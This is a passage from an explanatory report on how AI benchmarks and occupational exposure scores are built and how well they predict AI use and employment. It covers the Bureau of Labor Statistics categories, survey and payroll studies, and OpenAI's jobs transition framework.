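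Tests of basic computer use do not measure that skill. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5 scored 87.2% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the desktop benchmark that METR used, and Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%. Yet Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects. The freelance test runs on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not work. Models have to use free alternatives, so their scores may be lower than they would be with the tools a studio buys.

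None of the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed includes conversation. The model receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits the result. Human freelancers also send drafts, ask clients to clarify vague requests and advise against bad ideas. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models with high scores to change jobs rather than fully automate them, with people spending more time on planning, delegating and checking. For graphic designers, video editors and 3D modellers, this would mean high exposure in production work and much lower exposure in client work.

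### Benchmarks follow software, not employment

These tests are unusual because they cover design, office work and sales. Wang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET's job families and found that the benchmarks overwhelmingly test computer and mathematical work, mostly programming. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 7.6% of US employment.

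Much of the neglected work also takes place on computers:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Of the 19,179 examples in this comparison, only about 60 concerned legal work. Coverage of skills is similarly uneven. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They largely omit dealing with other people, which matters in most jobs.

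Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 for the matching, and its choices agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to establish an imbalance this large, but there are so few legal examples that a handful of errors could noticeably change the legal figure. The count also treats every example equally, so it measures where researchers have put their effort rather than how informative each test is.

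The researchers attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to describe and to check automatically. Coding benchmarks do not test whether an AI understands building regulations or tax law. The focus on programming can still be defended on the grounds that software can do many other kinds of work, so an AI that writes good code could also help an architect or an accountant.

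### How this biases a list of the fastest capabilities

A ranking of the fastest-improving capabilities can include only those that someone has measured repeatedly. Most such rankings omit management because few tests of it exist, so its absence isn't evidence that AI is improving slowly there.

The number of benchmarks in each field can also affect which field appears to be improving fastest. Suppose software has ten benchmarks and legal work has one, AI is improving equally fast on all eleven, and each measured rate is equally prone to random error. A software benchmark will have the highest measured rate ten times out of eleven. Averaging the benchmarks within each field removes this advantage, but the legal estimate will still be much less certain than the software estimate.

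Averaging does not help if developers train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks test. Models then really do improve faster at software work, partly because people chose to measure it. A forecaster can reasonably extend that trend while developers keep the same priorities. If developers turn to legal work next year, the past rate of progress in that field will be a poor guide to future progress.

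Some benchmark designers, including Kan and colleagues, choose fields where they expect AI to matter. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for selecting work by its share of the economy, because a top model is already not worth its price for many tasks. Choosing fields by AI's expected importance is sensible for tracking frontier models, but it favours fields where rapid progress is most likely, so the resulting scores are not a measure of AI's progress across the labour market.

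The Remote Labor Index helps check for this bias because it contains little conventional programming, and its best score still rose very quickly. Fast progress therefore extends to at least some design and multimedia work, which a list based on coding and mathematics benchmarks would have missed. The index has its own biases, since its projects had to be finished, easy to display and free of conversation. A fairer list would start from the work people do, as GDPval did, and mark a field as unknown when nobody has tested it more than once. Much of managers' daily work would still be marked unknown on that list.

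## Whether exposure scores predict use and employment

Exposure scores describe what AI could do, but most people who look up their occupation want to know what will happen to it. Researchers can now check the scores against surveys of AI use at work and payroll records. The scores predict use moderately well. Whether they predict employment depends on which workers researchers follow and which comparison group they choose.

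### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines five measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its exposure categories in August 2026 to help people plan careers. Three of the five measures behind them are theoretical. They are the 2021 Felten index, the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and ratings that Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang made with the same rubric and an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two come from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau combines them in three steps:

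1. It ranks the 831 occupations on each measure and converts the ranks to percentiles. If a measure leaves out an occupation, the bureau estimates the rank from the other measures and the occupation's broad group. It did this for 211 of the 4,155 ranks.
2. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two use-based ranks.
3. A clustering algorithm uses those two numbers to sort the occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

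Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40. The median is 0.85, however far the lowest rank falls below the other two. If its use-based ranks are 0.80 and 0.30, the median is their average, 0.55, so one unusual rank changes the result a great deal. The theoretical measures also describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, so recent progress can affect a category only through the records of use.

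According to TechInformed, 206 occupations are in the "very high" category, including web developers and customer service representatives. The "low" category covers occupations whose requirements fit current AI poorly and whose tasks rarely appear in usage records.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not use the categories in its employment projections. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) presents the categories as a separate product and assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected number of jobs would not change, because the method assumes full employment. Unequal gains would change the number, but the bureau has no data on which industries will gain most, so it adjusts individual occupations only where it finds convincing evidence.

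Exposure scores indirectly influence the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says staff used exposure estimates to decide which occupations to research first. A bureau presentation identifies these estimates as the Felten index and, later, the Eloundou ratings.

Two occupations in the same category can have opposite prospects. The bureau expects the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs. Steep declines often also have other causes. The bureau projects that telephone operators will lose nearly 28% of their jobs, which it attributes to automated phone systems.

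### Exposure explains about half the differences in use

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for their occupation, then marked the ones they did and, of those, the ones they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

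The researchers then checked how much of the variation in use across occupations each exposure score could explain:

| Exposure score | Variation in use explained |
|---|---|
| Felten index, 2021 | 53% |
| Eloundou ratings, full credit for added software | 50% |
| Eloundou ratings, half credit | 40% |
| Webb's patent measure | 23% |
| Eloundou ratings, no credit | 5% |
| A 2018 score for machine learning | under 1% |

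The 2023 ratings of what a chatbot could do alone barely predicted use two or three years later. Ratings that also counted software nobody had built yet predicted it ten times better, which supports including likely developments in a score. The Felten index predicted use best, even though it predates ChatGPT. That fits Rai's argument that the index mostly measures how cognitive a job is, since people who work with documents and data have more uses for a chatbot than people who clean or drive.

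The table compares actual use with the use predicted from the Eloundou ratings that give full credit for software. Some of the largest prediction errors were for clerical workers, whom most exposure studies rank among the most exposed.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
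| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks often handle confidential records and follow fixed procedures, while chief executives and teachers have more freedom to decide how they work. The figure for construction equipment operators is harder to believe. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so a list of the largest errors will include some that are due to chance.

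The figures for clerks may also be low because surveys of workers measure how many use AI as a tool but don't count work that AI has taken over. If a company installs an AI system that answers customers directly, its remaining representatives may truthfully report that they do not use AI. Low adoption by workers is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe from displacement.

Exposure scores are poor predictors of whether a particular person uses AI. Occupation explains about 18% of the variation in AI use between workers, and the better exposure scores explain 8% or 9%. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but only one in six occupations exceeds 70%.

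People who do the same tasks often differ in whether they use AI for them. The task alone explains 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it. Adding a separate effect for each person raises that to 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase. Bick and colleagues think experience with AI matters. Of the roughly five tasks a typical worker does, AI users who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more than newer users did. Early users may have been keener to begin with. But if learning explains even part of the difference, adoption will spread within exposed occupations for some time even if the models don't improve.

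### Observed exposure and the bias from one company's users

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, developed observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). A task counts if it passes two tests. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings must class it as exposed, with or without added software, and it must appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. The exposure of occupation $o$ is then

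$$\text{observed exposure}_o = \sum_t \tau_{ot}\, c_t\, a_t$$

where $\tau_{ot}$ is the share of working time spent on task $t$, $c_t$ is 1 if the task passes both tests and 0 if not, and $a_t$ depends on how people use Claude for it. Fully automated use gets a weight of 1, and use that assists a person gets ½. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on a task that firms have Claude do automatically, 30% on one where people use it as an assistant and 30% on tasks with no recorded use. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.40 + 0.15, or 0.55.

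Computer programmers rank first at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and then data entry keyers at 67%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. In computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, Claude covers 33% of the work, while 94% is feasible according to the Eloundou ratings. One task rated as fully exposed, authorising drug refills, never appeared in Claude's records.

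The programmers' high score partly reflects who uses Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, about 9 times its share of US employment, and 52% of enterprise use, about 15 times its share. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

To find out how much the source of usage data matters, they built ten versions of a score like Anthropic's that differed only in that source. For each version, they used the same method and census data to estimate how employment had changed since 2022 in more exposed occupations. With the earliest release of Claude's consumer data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the latest release, the fall was 0.22 points. With Claude's enterprise data,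 higher exposure was instead associated with a rise in employment, so the same company's records could support opposite conclusions about jobs.

Yin and Ogut also corrected the scores for how each platform's users differ from the workforce. This shrank the estimated effect by 93% for Anthropic's data, so that it was no longer statistically detectable, and by 42% for Microsoft's. The correction may go too far. Programmers are overrepresented partly because AI is especially useful for programming, so dividing by their overrepresentation removes some of that real difference as well as the bias.

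Companies also have to guess which occupation a conversation belongs to. Bick and colleagues point out that "edit written materials or documents" accounts for more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Many of those conversations probably came from lawyers, researchers and managers, who edit as part of a larger task.

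For every 10 points of observed exposure, the bureau's growth forecast for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. Massenkoff and McCrory treat this as modest support for the measure from an independent source, but the bureau had already used exposure scores to choose occupations for research. That overlap probably does not fully explain the result, because the Eloundou ratings alone show no such link. Yin and Ogut find that correcting for Claude's user base removes 45% of the link between observed exposure and projected growth.

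### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on employment comes from records kept by the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these monthly records to follow millions of US workers at tens of thousands of firms. The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared the most and least exposed groups within each age group.

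The study's main comparison is between workers at the same firm in the same month. If a bank freezes hiring because interest rates have risen, the freeze affects both its more exposed and less exposed staff, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to workers of the same age in the least exposed ones. More experienced workers showed no comparable decline.

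That 16% is a gap between two groups, not a count of lost jobs. The number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% from late 2022, while the number of older workers in them grew by 6–9%. Employers kept hiring young people for less exposed occupations, such as nursing aide, which accounts for much of the rest of the gap.

The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate work, but their employment grew in occupations where people mainly use it as an assistant. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff, although the classification of occupations depends on how Claude's users work with it.

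The researchers found similar results when they excluded technology firms, computer occupations or jobs that people can do remotely. The same exposure groups did not predict employment of young workers before language models became common. These checks make it less likely that a slump in the software industry fully explains the results. However, comparing workers within firms cannot control for changes that affect an occupation across all firms for reasons other than AI, and the researchers accept that other factors may play a part.

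In the August 2026 revision of their study, which uses data through June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate the gap at 19% and report that it has widened steadily since they first documented it. They find no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy.

### Studies that find little or nothing

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) looked at the whole workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the most exposed occupations should be falling. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change began before generative AI was in wide use, and none of the lab's exposure measures was related to changes in employment or unemployment. On October 14, 2026, the lab similarly found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists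 Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Their test could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so it rules out a white-collar recession but not a small effect. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 became 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation in a given month, though this result was barely statistically significant.

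Two September 2026 studies of graduates appear to contradict each other. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment among graduates of the most AI-exposed degree subjects fell by 5 percentage points and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

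### Why the answers differ

Many of these findings can be true together. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an exposed occupation. A 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment in that occupation by only 1.5%. A study of all ages could easily miss this, especially if employers also hired additional experienced staff.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of slower hiring. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed. Studies that group unemployed people by their last job leave out graduates who have never had one. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

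Fairlie and Wu's main comparison includes all recent graduates, so averaging computer science graduates with nurses and teachers could hide a large effect on the computer science graduates. The Census study looks at graduates in the most exposed subjects and also records their earnings, which would show whether they moved to worse jobs.

The comparison group matters just as much. The ADP study compares young people in exposed jobs with young people in less exposed ones. The less exposed group includes many healthcare workers, for whom demand is growing as the population ages, so the comparison could overstate AI's effect. Fairlie and Wu compare recent graduates with older graduates, which could hide part of the effect because AI may also affect some of the older graduates.

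There is fairly good evidence that young people's employment in exposed occupations has not kept pace with growth in other jobs. The evidence that AI caused this is weaker, and there is little sign so far of an effect on experienced workers or on total employment.

### What OpenAI adds to exposure

Demand for workers can stay strong in an occupation that is highly exposed to AI, as it has in radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists also check patients' histories, discuss results and sign the reports.

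*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, tries to account for such cases by adding two questions to exposure. One is whether the work needs a human because it is physical, because the law requires someone accountable, or because its value depends on a personal relationship. Court reporters, for example, have very high exposure scores, but in most US jurisdictions a person must certify the transcript.

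The other question is how much more of a service people would buy if it became cheaper, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand $\varepsilon$. If AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by a share $s$, and the price falls by the same share, then

$$\frac{\text{new employment}}{\text{old employment}} = (1 - s)(1 + |\varepsilon| s)$$

With $s$ at 10% and an elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15% more and employment rises by 3.5%. With an elasticity of −0.4, within the range Richmond gives for teachers, they buy only 4% more and employment falls by 6.4%. The formula assumes that labour is the only cost and that customers receive the whole saving, which is rarely true.

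Richmond sorts 921 occupations into four groups. The first column of figures is each group's share of US jobs. The next two columns compare the working time that language models could affect with the time that appears in ChatGPT's records.

| Group | Jobs | Theoretical exposure | Realised exposure | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
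| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) gives examples from each group: data entry, bookkeeping and customer service in the first, human resources specialists in the second, and software developers in the third. The term "reorganise" understates the possible effect on the second group, whose jobs keep a human role but may still decline in number.

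People use ChatGPT about three times as much in jobs at higher automation risk as in those facing less immediate change, which Richmond argues supports the framework. But theoretical exposure differs by about the same factor between the two groups. Realised exposure is between 22% and 31% of theoretical exposure in all four groups, and this share is highest in the jobs expected to grow. The usage data therefore mostly confirm that people use AI more where it can do more, and provide little evidence on whether the two added questions help.

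The unemployment figures do not yet support the framework either, because unemployment rose most in the group that was supposed to change least. Richmond accepts that AI has so far been hard to link to the overall labour market, and says the groups show where pressure is possible rather than forecast job losses.

OpenAI also has a stake in the answer because it sells the technology, wants governments to adopt its policy proposals, and benefits if people expect AI to change more jobs than it eliminates. Its GPT-5.4 models classified the occupations by their need for humans and estimated the elasticities, and the ChatGPT records are proprietary. Small choices could move millions of jobs between groups. For example, Richmond's definition of human necessity leaves out the general preference for dealing with a person, though that preference might protect many customer service representatives.

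The framework's basic reasoning does not depend on those ratings. In the year to May 2025, demand outweighed exposure for US medical secretaries, one of a set of 18 AI-exposed occupations. Their employment grew quickly because healthcare was booming, while employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6%, according to the Daily Herald.

### Whether rising exposure predicts later change

A forecast of exposure helps predict employment only if occupations change when their exposure rises. Most of the studies above instead take one score for each occupation and test whether employment has since grown more slowly where the score is high. Yin and Ogut note that researchers usually treat exposure as a fixed trait of an occupation.

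The steadily widening gap in the ADP data could be an effect of improving AI, but the gap would also widen if exposure had stopped rising in 2023 and employers were slowly adopting what AI could already do.

Dominski and colleagues come closest, since they compared employment with the rise in exposure instead of its level. But much of the rise happened during the same years as the employment changes, so they did not predict employment in advance. The occupations with the largest increases also ended up with high exposure, so it is hard to separate the effect of a rise from that of a high level.

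None of these studies shows that a rise in an occupation's exposure predicts a later change in its employment. A proper test would rate occupations under the same rules before and after a major advance, then check whether hiring slowed more in occupations whose exposure had jumped than in others that started at the same level. It would also need data on when employers adopted the technology. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) offer a way to date adoption. They search job adverts for positions that involve integrating generative AI into a firm's work, and follow junior and senior employment at those firms.

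Anthropic has released records of use repeatedly since December 2024. These could be used for such a test, but a rise in an occupation's observed exposure doesn't always mean that AI has become more capable. Exposure can rise because Claude improved, but also because Anthropic changed its prices or a large company in that field became a customer.
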